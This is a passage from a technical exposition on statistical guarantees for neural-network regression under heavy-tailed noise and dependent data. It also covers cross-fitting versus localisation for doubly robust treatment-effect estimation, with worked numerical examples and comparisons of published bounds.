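where N is the covering number, and ε\*² is then the order of the minimax rate. With probability at least 1 - 2exp(-cnε\*²), the minimiser lies within a constant times ε\* of its own mean. So does every function in the class whose training loss is within order ε\*² of the minimum. An inexact minimiser is therefore just as stable, provided its optimisation error is no larger than the minimax rate.

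The exponent nε\*² is again the effective dimension D. For β-smooth functions, log N(ε) is of order ε^(-d/β), so solving log N(ε\*) = nε\*² gives nε\*² = n^(d/(2β+d)), which is D. The effective dimension is therefore the metric entropy of the class at the scale of the error.

The result also explains slow rates in large convex classes. If the minimiser is always within order ε\* of its mean, any error above the minimax rate must come from bias, the distance between that mean and f₀. For β-smooth functions with d > 2β, the localised bound for the minimiser over the whole class was of order n^(-β/d), slower than the minimax rate. If the minimiser really is that slow at fixed inputs, the fit is close to its mean with high probability, but the mean is so far from f₀ that the error exceeds the minimax rate on almost every sample.

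## Heavy-tailed noise and dependent observations

A failure probability of exp(-n^a) means that the average loss is far from its mean on almost no samples. To prove this, the papers assume that the noise is bounded or has tails as light as a normal distribution's, so one outcome cannot move the average far. They also assume that the observations are independent, so large errors rarely fall in the same direction. Financial returns often have much heavier tails, and successive measurements over time are rarely independent.

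### One outlier and the sample mean

In the simplest regression problem, f₀ = 0 and the class contains only constants, so least squares returns the sample mean of the outcomes. Let n = 10,000, and let the noise be 1,000 or -1,000 with probability one in two million each and zero otherwise, so that its variance is 1. About 1% of samples contain one of these nonzero values, and the sample mean is then 0.1 or -0.1. The squared error is 0.01, which is 100 times its expected value of 1/n. Under standard normal noise, a mean this far from zero has a probability of about 10⁻²³.

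The same calculation works for any number p of finite moments. Suppose the noise is a or -a with total probability a^(-p) and zero otherwise, so that E|ξ|^p = 1. One such value moves the mean by a/n, so it produces a squared error of t if a = n√t. The probability that a sample contains one is about

n · a^(-p) = n^(1-p) t^(-p/2).

For a fixed t, this decays as a power of n. More finite moments make the decay faster, but no finite number of moments p gives a rate of exp(-n^a).

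The weak high-probability guarantee under heavy-tailed noise is due to the sample mean rather than the data. *New Empirical Process Tools* takes Catoni's mean estimator as its model of robustness. This estimator needs only a finite variance, and its squared error is at most of order γ/n with probability at least 1 - δ, where γ = log(1/δ). The general guarantee for the sample mean is of order 1/(nδ). At δ = 10⁻⁶, γ is about 14, while 1/δ is a million. The analyst has to fix δ in advance because Catoni's estimator depends on it.

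### Least squares networks with p finite moments

Outliers harm a network more than they harm a sample mean. *How do noise tails impact on deep ReLU networks?* (Fan, Gu and Zhou, 2022) studies fully connected ReLU networks with unrestricted weights and capped outputs, assuming only that E|ξ|^p is bounded at every input for some p ≥ 2. S denotes the squared product of width and depth, (HL)², which is the order of the pseudo-dimension up to a logarithm.

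The paper's key example has f₀ = 0, outputs capped at 1 in absolute value, and noise that equals ±(n/S)^(1/p) with total probability S/n and zero otherwise. About S observations are then outliers. A network of this size can equal 1 at the positive outliers, -1 at the negative ones, and a constant u almost everywhere else. For n = 10,000, S = 100 and p = 2, there are about 100 outliers of size 10. Moving the fit from 0 to 1 at an outlier of 10 cuts its squared loss from 100 to 81, and doing the same at every outlier, with the matching sign, lowers the average loss by about 0.19. The network can therefore take u² = 0.19 elsewhere and still have a training loss no larger than that of the true function. Its squared L2 error is then about 0.19, while S/n, the usual estimation error under light-tailed noise, is 0.01.

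This happens on nearly every sample, so heavy tails can slow the convergence rate as well as raise the failure probability. The network in this example is not the exact minimiser, because setting u = 0 gives an even lower training loss. Fan and colleagues prove their lower bound for approximate minimisers, whose training loss exceeds the minimum by at most the order of the claimed error. They believe this restriction is an artefact of the proof.

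Their upper bound for least squares covers approximate minimisers too. Let V = S log(HL) log n/n, which is the estimation error under light-tailed noise, and let ε be the approximation error. For every s ≥ 1, the squared L2 error exceeds a constant times

s (ε² + V^(1-1/p))

with probability at most of order s^(-p), plus an exponentially small term that does not depend on s. To reach a failure probability of δ, we need s to be about δ^(-1/p). With p = 2, the level rises 10-fold for δ = 0.01 and 1,000-fold for δ = 10⁻⁶. This is better than Markov's inequality but far worse than adding γ/n.

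### The Huber loss

The Huber loss limits the influence of each outlier. With threshold κ, the loss of a residual x is

- x²/2 if |x| ≤ κ, and
- κ|x| - κ²/2 if |x| > κ.

The slope of the Huber loss never exceeds κ in absolute value, so an outlier of size 1,000 influences the fit no more than a residual of size κ. When κ is infinite, the Huber loss is the squared loss.

The Huber loss can introduce bias when the noise is skewed. For example, noise that equals 9 with probability 0.1 and -1 with probability 0.9 has mean zero, but the constant that minimises the expected Huber loss is -0.78 for κ = 2 and -0.11 for κ = 8. It reaches the correct value of 0 only once κ reaches 9. Fan and colleagues prove that the squared bias is at most of order κ^(-2(p-1)).

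A larger κ reduces the bias but raises the estimation error, which is of order κV as long as κ is below about V^(-1/p). The factor κ appears because the losses of two capped networks can differ by up to 2Mκ on one observation, and Bernstein-type inequalities multiply this range by the complexity over n. Setting κV equal to κ^(-2(p-1)) gives

κ = V^(-1/(2p-1)) and a squared error of order V^(1-1/(2p-1)).

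For V = 0.01 and p = 2, the best κ is 4.6. The squared error is then of order 0.046, compared with 0.1 for least squares and 0.01 under light-tailed noise.

Balancing this error against the approximation error gives the rates for a β-smooth function of d inputs. Up to logarithms, the squared error is of order

n^(-2βν/(2β+dν)),

where ν is 1 - 1/p for least squares and 1 - 1/(2p-1) for the Huber loss with the best κ. Light-tailed noise corresponds to ν = 1. For β = 2, d = 4 and n = 10,000, the rates before constants are as follows.

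| Finite moments p | Least squares | Huber loss, best κ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.046 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| Light tails | 0.010 | 0.010 |

For both losses, Fan and colleagues prove lower bounds that match the upper bounds up to logarithmic factors, again for approximate minimisers. These lower bounds hold for any choice of width, depth or κ above a fixed constant. The rates also hold for compositions of simpler functions, with β and d replaced by the smoothness and number of variables of the hardest component.

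The two losses differ more in their failure probabilities. The probability that the squared error exceeds s times the rate is at most of order s^(-p) for least squares and exp(-s n^a/c) for the tuned Huber loss. Here c is a constant, a = dν/(2β+dν), and the exponent -s n^a/c omits a logarithmic factor. With β = 2, d = 4 and p = 2, a is 0.4, so n^a is about 40 at n = 10,000. This analysis gives the exponential bound only while κ is at most of order s V^(-1/p). For larger κ, the bound again includes the polynomial term s^(-p).

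If the noise is symmetric around zero, the Huber loss has no bias, so κ can stay constant. Fan and colleagues then need only a finite E|ξ| to obtain the minimax rate up to logarithms, with a failure probability of order exp(-s n^(d/(2β+d))/c). Symmetry does not help least squares, since the noise in the outlier example is already symmetric.

Switching to the Huber loss takes one line of code, but the best κ depends on p and β, which the analyst rarely knows. A simpler alternative is to cap the outcomes at κ and keep the squared loss. Fan and colleagues expect this to match the Huber rate for skewed noise but not the faster rate for symmetric noise, because the cap applies to f₀(X) + ξ, which is not symmetric around zero even when ξ is.

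### Noise with exponential tails

Sub-exponential noise lies between normal noise and noise with only a few finite moments. The probability that it exceeds t falls like exp(-t/K) for some scale K, compared with exp(-t²/(2σ²)) for normal noise. Sub-exponential noise arises in variance estimation because the square of a normal variable is sub-exponential.

Madrid Padilla, Madrid Padilla and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Interval Construction and Conditional Variance Estimation with Dense ReLU Networks*, estimate both the regression function and the variance of the noise at each input. They fit one network by least squares, then fit another to its squared residuals on an independent second sample, so that the residuals do not come from data used to fit the first network.

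One approach keeps the squared loss and clips the fitted network. The clipping level must be at least 8 times the sum of the largest value of |f₀| and a level U that the noise in the sample exceeds with vanishing probability. For sub-exponential noise with scale K, all n noise values are below K log(2n/δ) in absolute value with probability at least 1 - δ. With K = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 14.5, compared with 5.4 for standard normal noise. When δ is a power of 1/n, the bound grows like log n, so clipping adds only logarithmic factors to the error bound.

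A failure probability of exp(-n^a) slows the rate, as it does for truncated sub-Gaussian outcomes. The clipping level U must be of order n^a instead of n^(a/2), so the estimation error rises by a factor of about n^(2a) if it again grows with U^2.

### Infinite variance and bounds for every δ

*New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks* extends the Huber analysis to any p > 1, which includes noise with infinite variance. Let n̄ = n/(S log(HL)) be the sample size per unit of network complexity. For every δ between 0 and 1 and every κ above a fixed constant, the squared L2 error is, with probability at least 1 - δ, at most a constant times the sum of

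- a deviation term, κ log(2/δ)/n if the variance is finite and κ² log(2/δ)/n if it is infinite,
- the statistical error in the table below,
- the squared approximation error, and
- the squared bias κ^(-2(p-1)).

| Noise | κ well below n̄^(1/p) | κ well above n̄^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|
| Finite variance, p ≥ 2 | κ/n̄ | n̄^(-(1-1/p)) |
| Infinite variance, 1 < p < 2 | κ²/n̄ | n̄^(-(1-1/p)) |

The table leaves out logarithmic factors. The formula for the rate changes where the variance becomes infinite and again at κ = n̄^(1/p). When κ is larger than this, nearly all residuals lie below κ, so the Huber loss behaves like the squared loss.

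The bound of Fan and colleagues multiplies every error term by s, whereas here δ affects only the deviation term, κγ/n. Because κ grows with n, the exponent γ for the tuned Huber loss is smaller than n times the rate. For p = 2, β = 2 and d = 4, n times the rate is n^0.6, but κ grows like n^0.2, so κγ/n reaches the rate when γ is about n^0.4.

The new bound has an exponential tail for every finite κ, but it weakens as κ grows. Take n = 10,000, n̄ = 100 and p = 2, and ignore constants. For κ above 10, the statistical error is 0.1, and the deviation term stays below it if γ is at most 1,000/κ. That allows γ = 100 at κ = 10, but only γ = 1 at κ = 1,000. Least squares has an infinite κ, so the bound does not apply to it.

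When the variance is infinite, the statistical error κ²/n̄ equals the squared bias at κ = n̄^(1/(2p)). The squared error is then of order n̄^(-(1-1/p)), the same as for least squares. In these upper bounds, the Huber loss improves the failure probability but not the rate. The factor κ² may not be sharp, because noise capped at κ has a second moment at most of order κ^(2-p), much smaller than κ². Ding and colleagues compare their bound with a matching lower bound only for p ≥ 2.

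Their results for least squares locate a third transition, the number of moments p at which heavy tails stop affecting the rate. For a network class, every finite p slows the rate, because a network can jump to an outlier and back within a tiny region, which smooth functions cannot do. For least squares over all functions of one input with smoothness β = 2, the threshold is p = 7/3, slightly below the 5/2 that Fan and colleagues quote from earlier work. With ten inputs it is only 5/4, because the minimiser over so large a class already converges at the slow rate n^(-1/5), which hides the effect of the noise.

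This suggests training networks under a limit on how steep the fitted function can be. Fan and colleagues expect that least squares would then reach the minimax rate for p ≥ 2 + d, if such networks approximate smooth functions as well as unrestricted ones do. It is not known whether they do, and no efficient algorithm solves the constrained problem.

Quantile regression does not require the noise to have any finite moments, or even a mean. Its loss for the median is proportional to the absolute residual, and other quantiles weight positive and negative residuals differently. Ding and colleagues assume that the outcome's density at each input is bounded, and bounded away from zero near the quantile. With probability at least 1 - δ, the squared L2 distance to the true quantile function is then at most of order log(2/δ)/n̄ + ε², up to logarithmic factors. But γ now multiplies the whole complexity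 term, so δ = 10⁻⁶ makes that term about 14 times larger. Median regression also estimates f₀ only when the median equals the mean, as it does for symmetric noise with a finite mean.

### Blocking a time series

Dependence reduces the information in a sample. If every observation appeared ten times in a row, n observations would carry only as much information as n/10 distinct ones. Blocking deals with milder dependence by splitting a time series into pieces separated by gaps. If the gaps are long enough, the pieces are nearly independent, and the number of pieces replaces n in the exponential inequalities.

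The proof needs a measure of how quickly the series' dependence on its past decays. The β-mixing coefficient at lag q measures how much the observations up to some time change the probabilities of events q steps later. It is the largest such change over all events, averaged over the possible pasts. A series is exponentially β-mixing if the coefficient is at most c₁ exp(-c₂q) for positive constants c₁ and c₂. One example is a series in which each value is 1/√2 times the previous one plus independent normal noise.

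For dependent data, Kohler and colleagues split the sample into q interleaved subsamples, where q is (log n)² rounded up. The first subsample contains observations 1, 1 + q, 1 + 2q and so on, and the second contains observations 2, 2 + q, 2 + 2q and so on. For n = 10,000, this gives 85 subsamples of about 118 observations each.

1. **Coupling.** For each subsample, there are independent observations with the same distribution that agree with it exactly, except with probability at most (n/q) c₁ exp(-c₂q). With c₁ = c₂ = 1 and n = 10,000, this is about 10⁻³⁵.
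2. **Concentration.** Theorem 11.4 applies to the independent copies, with n/q in place of n in the exponent.
3. **Averaging.** The average loss over the whole sample is a weighted average of the subsample averages, so its largest deviation over the network class is at most the average of theirs.

Kohler and colleagues integrate the tail to bound the expected error. They use gradient descent to train all the weights of a network made up of many small subnetworks with logistic units. If E[exp(cY²)] is finite for some c > 0 and the inputs are bounded, the expected squared L2 error is at most of order n^(-2β/(2β+d)+η) for every η > 0. This is the same rate as for independent data, because n^η absorbs the extra (log n)² factor. If the inputs lie on a surface of dimension d\*, d\* replaces d.

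The theorem also holds when dependence decays more slowly, with a mixing coefficient of order exp(-c₂q^θ) for some θ between 0 and 1. The spacing must then be (log n)^(2/θ). For θ = 1/2 and n = 10,000, that is about 7,200, which leaves one or two observations in each subsample, so the guarantee is only asymptotic in this case.

The same steps yield a high-probability bound, which the theorem does not state. If outcomes lie between -M and M, the uniform inequality fails at level u with probability at most

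14 q N₁ exp(-nu/(5136M²q)) + n c₁ exp(-c₂q),

apart from rounding, where N₁ is the covering number at the sample points. The last term does not depend on u, so only a wider spacing can reduce it. With c₁ = c₂ = 1 and n = 10,000, keeping it below δ/2 requires q = 15 for δ = 0.01, q = 24 for δ = 10⁻⁶ and q = 110 for δ = e^(-100). The subsamples shrink from 667 observations to 417 and then to 91.

As a result, q has to grow in proportion to γ, and the error level is of order q(log N₁ + γ)/n. A smaller δ therefore scales up the complexity term instead of only adding γ/n to it. With a spacing of (log n)², the failure probability can be smaller than every power of 1/n, but not as small as exp(-n^a). A spacing large enough to reach exp(-n^a) raises the estimation error by a factor of about n^a.

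### A PAC-Bayes bound for Markov chains

Alquier and Kengne (2025), in *Minimax optimality of deep neural networks on dependent data via PAC-Bayes bounds*, avoid this loss by using a concentration inequality that applies directly to dependent data. PAC-Bayes theory bounds the error of a predictor drawn at random from a data-dependent distribution. The complexity term in the bound measures how far this distribution is from a prior fixed before the data are observed.

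The prior puts more weight on networks with few non-zero parameters and draws the values of those parameters uniformly from an interval. The method multiplies the prior density of each network by exp(-λRₙ(f)), where Rₙ is the training loss, and draws one network from the resulting distribution. With λ = 0 the data have no influence, and as λ grows the draw concentrates on the empirical risk minimiser.

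They assume that the observations form a stationary Markov chain, in which the next observation depends on the past only through the current one. Its pseudo-spectral gap g measures how quickly the effect of the starting point fades. If, from every starting point, the probability of each event after T steps is within 1/4 of its long-run value, then g is at least 1/(2T).

In one of their examples, each input comes from one of two halves of the input cube, and the process switches halves with probability w ≤ 1/2 at each step. Then g = 4w(1 - w). If w = 1/2, the inputs are independent and g = 1. If w = 0.01, g is about 0.04, and 10,000 observations count as only about 400 independent ones.

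For a β-smooth f₀, bounded outcomes and sparse networks of suitable size, the squared L2 error is, with probability at least 1 - δ over both the data and the random draw, at most a constant times

log³(ng)/(ng)^(2β/(2β+d)) + (γ + C)/(ng),

where C depends on the loss. This is the familiar bound with ng in place of n. Since γ is again only an added term, it can grow to about (ng)^(d/(2β+d)), and the failure probability is exponentially small in a power of ng. If the noise is sub-Gaussian instead of bounded, γ + log n replaces γ and the failure probability is at most 2δ. For β = 2, d = 4 and n = 10,000, the rate without logarithms is 0.01 for independent inputs and 0.05 for the chain with w = 0.01.

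The estimator has two practical drawbacks. Drawing a network from this distribution is computationally hard, so most users rely on approximations that the theorem does not cover. The right λ is also proportional to ng, so the analyst needs a lower bound on g. Alquier and Kengne point out that one can estimate g from a single series when the chain has finitely many states, but probably not in general when it has infinitely many, as with continuous inputs.

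### Comparing the bounds

All these results on dependent data require light-tailed outcomes. Ding and colleagues leave extending one of their main inequalities to β-mixing series for future research. The table therefore lists heavy tails and dependence separately. Its rates are for the squared L2 error and omit logarithmic factors. Wherever the table lists a value of ν, the rate is n^(-2βν/(2β+dν)). For the Huber loss with infinite variance and for quantile regression, the rate combines the error bound of Ding and colleagues with the approximation error for β-smooth functions.

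| Assumption on the data | Estimator | Rate | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, p ≥ 2 moments | Least squares (Fan and colleagues) | ν = 1 - 1/p | Order s^(-p) at s times the rate |
| Independent, p ≥ 2 moments | Huber, best κ (Fan and colleagues) | ν = 1 - 1/(2p-1) | Order exp(-s n^a/c), a = dν/(2β+dν) |
| Independent, symmetric noise, finite E\|ξ\| | Huber, constant κ (Fan and colleagues) | ν = 1 | Order exp(-s n^a/c), a = d/(2β+d) |
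| Independent, 1 < p < 2 moments | Huber, best κ (Ding and colleagues) | ν = 1 - 1/p | Any δ, adding κ²γ/n to the error |
| Independent, no moments, regular density | Quantile regression (Ding and colleagues) | ν = 1 | Any δ, multiplying the complexity term by γ |
| Exponentially β-mixing, E[exp(cY²)] finite | Gradient descent (Kohler and colleagues) | n^(-2β/(2β+d)+η) for every η > 0 | None stated; the bound is on the mean |
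| Markov chain with gap g, bounded outcomes | Random draw (Alquier and Kengne) | (ng)^(-2β/(2β+d)) | Any δ, adding γ/(ng) to the error |

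## Cross-fitting and localisation in causal inference

Economists and medical researchers often fit a regression function only to estimate a single number, such as the average effect of a treatment. The regression function is then called a nuisance function. A confidence interval for the effect is valid only if the networks' errors in estimating this function change the final number by much less than 1/√n, the usual order of the sampling error. Sample splitting is one way to ensure this. Farrell and colleagues instead use all the data for every step and rely on localisation.

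### The average treatment effect

For each of n subjects, we observe inputs X, an outcome Y and a treatment indicator T, which is 1 for treated subjects and 0 for the others. Each subject has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with treatment and Y(0) without it, and we only ever see the one that matches T. The average treatment effect is

τ = E[Y(1) - Y(0)].

The difference between the average outcomes of treated and untreated subjects can be misleading. If a shop mails catalogues mainly to its best customers, the recipients would have spent more even without the catalogue. To correct for this, an analyst estimates three functions:

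- μ₁(x), the mean outcome with treatment for subjects with inputs x,
- μ₀(x), the mean outcome without treatment, and
- π(x), the probability of treatment for subjects with inputs x, which statisticians call the propensity score.

The correction assumes that, among subjects with the same inputs, treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes. It also assumes that the propensity score stays between c and 1 - c for some c > 0, so that every kind of subject appears in both groups. Then τ = E[μ₁(X) - μ₀(X)], and a network can learn μ₁ from the treated subjects and μ₀ from the others.

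The obvious estimate of the average treatment effect is the average of μ̂₁(X) - μ̂₀(X) over the sample. Kennedy (2022) points out in the review *Semiparametric Doubly Robust Targeted Double Machine Learning* that the bias of this estimate is the average bias of the fitted functions, which is generally larger than 1/√n. For example, a network μ̂₁ with a squared L2 error of 0.01 could lie 0.1 below the true function at every input. Even if μ̂₀ were exact, the estimate would be 0.1 too low, while the sampling error at n = 10,000 is of order 0.01.

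### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator corrects the fitted functions with the residuals of the observed outcomes:

τ̂ = (1/n) Σ [ μ̂₁(Xᵢ) - μ̂₀(Xᵢ) + Tᵢ(Yᵢ - μ̂₁(Xᵢ))/π̂(Xᵢ) - (1 - Tᵢ)(Yᵢ - μ̂₀(Xᵢ))/(1 - π̂(Xᵢ)) ].

If μ̂₁ is too low for some kind of subject, treated subjects of that kind have positive residuals on average. Dividing these residuals by π̂ scales them up to represent the untreated subjects as well. The estimator is consistent if either the outcome functions or the propensity score is correct.

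Suppose that μ₁ = 5 and π = 0.5 at some input, and the networks estimate them as 4 and 0.4. The corrected value for the treated outcome averages 4 + 0.5 × (5 - 4)/0.4 = 5.25. Its error of 0.25 is the product of the two networks' errors, 1 and 0.1, divided by 0.4. The regression alone would be off by 1, and weighting the treated outcomes by 1/π̂ without a regression would give 6.25, an error of 1.25.

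### Three sources of error

The two halves of τ̂ behave alike, so we can follow the treated half, which estimates θ = E[Y(1)]. Write μ for μ₁, and let ψ = μ(X) + T(Y - μ(X))/π(X) be the corrected value that uses the true functions. Rearranging the formula splits the error of the estimate exactly into three parts, in which every function is evaluated at Xᵢ:

1. **Sampling term:** (1/n) Σ (ψᵢ - θ).
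2. **Product term:** (1/n) Σ Tᵢ(μ - μ̂)(1/π̂ - 1/π).
3. **Double-dipping term:** (1/n) Σ (μ̂ - μ)(1 - Tᵢ/π) + (1/n) Σ Tᵢ(Yᵢ - μ)(1/π̂ - 1/π).

The sampling term is an average of n independent variables with mean zero, so it is approximately normal. If the noise has variance 1, μ is constant and half the subjects receive treatment, the term's standard deviation is √(2/n), or 0.014 at n = 10,000. This term would remain even if we knew all the nuisance functions.

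If π and π̂ are both at least c, the product term is at most 1/c² times the product of the root mean square errors of μ̂ and π̂ at the sample points. It is negligible if both errors are much smaller than n^(-1/4), which is 0.1 at n = 10,000. One network can be less accurate if the other is more accurate.

Kennedy uses "double-dipping" to mean using the same data to fit the networks and to average the result. The second average in the double-dipping term causes little trouble, because the propensity network is trained only on T and X. Given T and X, the outcome noise Y - μ still has mean zero, so the average is small once π̂ is close to π. The first average has mean zero for a fixed function μ̂, because T has mean π(X) given X. But if the analyst trained μ̂ on the same treated subjects, μ̂ - μ can depend on T, and the average may no longer have mean zero.

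Consider a network that passes through the outcomes of all treated subjects in the training data but lies 0.1 below μ everywhere else. Its squared L2 error is 0.01, because isolated points contribute nothing. Suppose π = 0.5 and is known exactly. The corrected value for a treated subject is then the outcome, which is right on average, while the value for an untreated subject is 0.1 too low. The estimate of θ is therefore 0.05 too low, more than three times the standard deviation of the sampling term.

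Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, give an example in a model where the treatment has the same effect on everyone. They set each subject's fitted value to the true regression value plus n^(-1/2+ε) times the deviation of that subject's outcome from that value, for a small ε > 0. The fitted values converge almost as fast as 1/√n, but the error in the estimated treatment effect, multiplied by √n, grows like n^ε.

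### Limiting the complexity of the class

Statisticians traditionally control the double-dipping term with the Donsker condition. A class of functions is Donsker if √n times the gap between sample average and mean converges, over the whole class at once, to a Gaussian process that varies continuously from function to function. If μ̂ lies in such a class and converges to μ, the gap for μ̂ differs from the gap for μ by much less than 1/√n, even when μ̂ is fitted to the same data. A sufficient condition is that Dudley's integral of √(log N(τ)) stays finite as its lower limit goes to zero, uniformly over the distributions that define the distance.

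For β-smooth functions of d inputs, the entropy integral is finite when β exceeds d/2, so the class is Donsker. Functions of one variable with bounded total variation also form a Donsker class.

The Donsker condition suits a fixed function class, but Chernozhukov and colleagues show how it fails when the class grows with n, as network classes do in most theorems on rates. Even linear functions of p inputs with coefficient vectors of length at most 1 have metric entropy of order p, so if p grows with n, no single Donsker class contains them all.

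A proof can instead allow the complexity to grow slowly with n. For networks with pseudo-dimension P at distance r from μ, the localised complexity is of order r√(P log n/n), and it must be much smaller than 1/√n. Since r² is at least of order P log n/n in the localised bound, P log n must be much smaller than √n. With a million observations, and ignoring constants, P would have to be well below 72.

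### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting removes the double-dipping term without limiting the class. For the average treatment effect it works as follows:

1. Divide the n subjects at random into K folds of equal size.
2. For each fold, fit μ̂₁, μ̂₀ and π̂ on the subjects in all the other folds.
3. Use these networks to compute the corrected difference, which is the expression in square brackets in the formula for τ̂, for each subject in the fold.
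4. Average the n corrected differences. Their sample variance divided by n estimates the variance of τ̂, and τ̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is an approximate 95% confidence interval.

Cross-fitting uses every subject both to fit the nuisance functions and to compute the final average. Chernozhukov and colleagues use the term "double machine learning" for combining cross-fitting with estimators that, like the doubly robust one, are insensitive to small errors in the nuisance functions. They found that four or five folds worked better than two in a range of data sets and simulations.

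The proof conditions on the other folds, which makes μ̂ a fixed function. The double-dipping terms (μ̂ - μ)(1 - T/π) in the current fold are then independent with mean zero, and each has variance at most (1/c - 1) times the squared L2 error of μ̂. By Chebyshev's inequality, their average over a fold of size n/K is of order √(K/n) times the L2 error. With five folds, n = 10,000, π = 0.5 and a squared L2 error of 0.01, this average has a standard deviation of at most 0.1/√2,000 = 0.0022, and averaging over the folds cannot increase it. The sampling term's standard deviation is 0.014, more than six times as large. For the example network that passes through its training outcomes, cross-fitting removes the bias completely, because the corrected values are right on average for subjects outside the training data.

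Kennedy traces sample splitting in this kind of problem to Hasminskii and Ibragimov (1978). Chernozhukov and colleagues credit Bickel (1982) with estimating nuisance functions on a vanishing fraction of the sample and Schick (1986) with extending this to two equal halves. They took the term "cross-fitting" partly from Fan and others (2012), an article on estimating the noise level in high-dimensional regression.

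Cross-fitting does not need exponentially small failure probabilities, because Chernozhukov and colleagues require only that the errors of the nuisance estimates are small with probability at least 1 - Δ, where Δ tends to zero at any speed. A bound on the expected squared error, such as Schmidt-Hieber's, is therefore enough. Five folds and three nuisance functions require 15 networks, so a failure probability of 0.001 for each is small enough. The 95% interval already misses the true effect one time in twenty, so networks that fail with probability e^(-100) would not make the interval noticeably more reliable. The theorem also requires the estimated propensity scores to stay away from 0 and 1, which an analyst can enforce by clipping them.

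### Localisation in place of splitting

Farrell and colleagues fit fully connected networks to the whole sample and average over the same sample. Their Theorem 3 makes the resulting intervals valid under three conditions on the networks, all measured at the sample points:

- **(a)** The mean squared errors of μ̂ and π̂ tend to zero.
- **(b)** The product of their root mean square errors is much smaller than 1/√n.
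- **(c)** The average of (μ̂ - μ)(1 - T/π) is much smaller than 1/√n.

Conditions (a) and (b) follow from their error bound for networks, which holds at both training and new inputs. Condition (c) is the critical part of the double-dipping term, and they consider it the strongest of the three.

They verify condition (c) by reusing the localisation argument from their error bound, which places μ̂ within distance r of μ with high probability. They apply it to the products (f - μ)(1 - T/π) for all networks f within that distance. These products have mean zero and variance at most a constant times r², and their Rademacher complexity is at most of order r². The average of the products is therefore at most a constant times r² for every such network, including μ̂, so the double-dipping term is at most of the order of the squared L2 error.

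Cross-fitting gives a bound of order r/√n. At n = 10,000 and r = 0.1, ignoring constants, this is 0.001, while the localised bound r² is 0.01, as large as the sampling error. The localised bound becomes negligible relative to the sampling error only if the squared L2 error tends to zero faster than n^(-1/2). For their fully connected networks, the squared error is of order n^(-β/(β+d)), up to logarithms, so β must exceed d. With ten inputs, the outcome functions need at least 11 bounded derivatives.

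The table gives the smoothness each approach requires, where β_μ is the smoothness of the outcome functions and β_π is that of the propensity score. For cross-fitting, the requirements follow from keeping the product of the two L2 errors below 1/√n.

| Squared L2 error of the networks | All data, with localisation | Cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| n^(-β/(β+d)), the fully connected networks of Farrell and colleagues | β_μ > d and β_π > d | β_μβ_π > d² |
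| n^(-2β/(2β+d)), the minimax rate | β_μ > d/2 and β_π > d/2 | β_μβ_π > d²/4 |
| Any rate, with π known from a randomised experiment | β_μ > d, or d/2 at the minimax rate | Consistency of the outcome networks |

With four inputs and networks that attain the minimax rate, cross-fitting can handle an outcome function with one derivative if the propensity score has more than four. Localisation needs the outcome function to have more than two derivatives, however smooth the propensity score is. Chernozhukov and colleagues make a similar comparison for sparse linear models. With n = 10,000, cross-fitting can handle an outcome regression with 500 non-zero coefficients if the propensity score has 2, because it only needs the product of the two numbers, here 1,000, to be well below n. Without splitting, the sum of their squares would have to be well below n, but 500² alone is 250,000.

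Neither approach helps if the functions are very rough relative to the number of inputs. Kennedy gives the example of functions with five derivatives and 50 inputs, where the best possible L2 error is of order n^(-1/12). At n = 10,000 this is 0.46 before constants, compared with the 0.1 that n^(-1/4) allows.

### Does splitting cost too much data?

Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that cross-fitting would weaken their conditions. They keep the full sample because deep networks need a lot of data, so the weaker conditions may not be worth the loss of accuracy in finite samples. They do not estimate that loss.

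The rates suggest that five-fold cross-fitting increases a network's error only modestly. Each network trains on 80% of the sample, which raises the squared L2 error by a factor of (1/0.8)^(2β/(2β+d)) at the minimax rate. This factor is 1.12 for β = 2 and d = 4, and it is below 1.25 for every β and d. With two folds, the factor is the same as for holding out half of the data, which is 1.41 in this example. If a network's accuracy follows its rate, the larger drawback of five folds is computing time, because the analyst trains each network five times.

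The localisation argument also limits the size of the network. The theorem assumes that n exceeds the pseudo-dimension of the class, and condition (c) is stricter, requiring a squared error below n^(-1/2). A network that can fit all its training outcomes exactly violates both, and its double-dipping term can be large, as in the earlier example. The cross-fitting argument still applies to such networks as long as they predict new subjects well.

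### The simulations of Farrell, Liang and Misra

Farrell and colleagues tested their intervals on simulated data with known treatment effects. Each data set had 10,000 subjects and either 20 or 100 inputs. The propensity score was either 0.5 for everyone or varied with the inputs between about 0.30 and 0.75. The outcome functions were either linear or quadratic with interactions between inputs, and the noise was standard normal. They drew 1,000 data sets for each of the eight resulting designs and fitted nine architectures without regularisation. The architectures ranged from three layers of 20, 15 and 5 units to deep networks with 80 units in every layer.

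Across the 72 combinations, the 95% intervals contained the true effect between 90.2% and 96.4% of the time. With 1,000 data sets per combination, the standard error of these coverage rates is about 0.7 percentage points, so the lowest rates are well below the target. They occur with 100 inputs and quadratic outcomes, where average coverage over the nine architectures is 93.1% with a constant propensity score and 92.4% with a varying one. With 20 inputs or linear outcomes, coverage is at least 92.4% in every combination.

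The two lowest coverage rates, 90.2% and 90.5%, belong to the network with four layers of 80 units. With 100 inputs it has 27,601 parameters, almost three times the number of observations. Its bias is below 0.002, so the undercoverage comes from its intervals, which are the shortest of the nine at about 0.147 and would need to be about 18% longer to reach 95%. The intervals are probably too short because the network fits some of the noise in its training data, which makes the residuals in the variance estimate too small. Cross-fitting would compute those residuals on subjects outside the training data. The published tables contain no cross-fitted estimates, so they do not show how much this would improve coverage.

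The simulations do not test the smoothness condition either, because linear and quadratic functions have bounded derivatives of every order, so β > d holds even with 100 inputs. When Farrell and colleagues added dropout (switching off random units during training) and other regularisation, coverage mostly stayed accurate, but bias and interval length increased.

They applied their estimators to data from a randomised experiment in which a US retailer sent a catalogue to two thirds of 292,657 customers. Eight architectures gave estimates between $2.37 and $2.61 of extra spending per customer, and the simple difference in means was $2.56. The networks did not make the estimate more precise. Their 95% intervals were $0.65 to $0.70 wide, and we calculate from the published group means and standard deviations that the usual interval for the difference in means is $0.65 wide. In a placebo test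 that used only untreated customers and randomly labelled half of them as treated, the estimated effect was -$0.02.

Because the retailer randomised the mailing, this application provides little evidence about the product term. It shows that the procedure does not distort an estimate that is already reliable.

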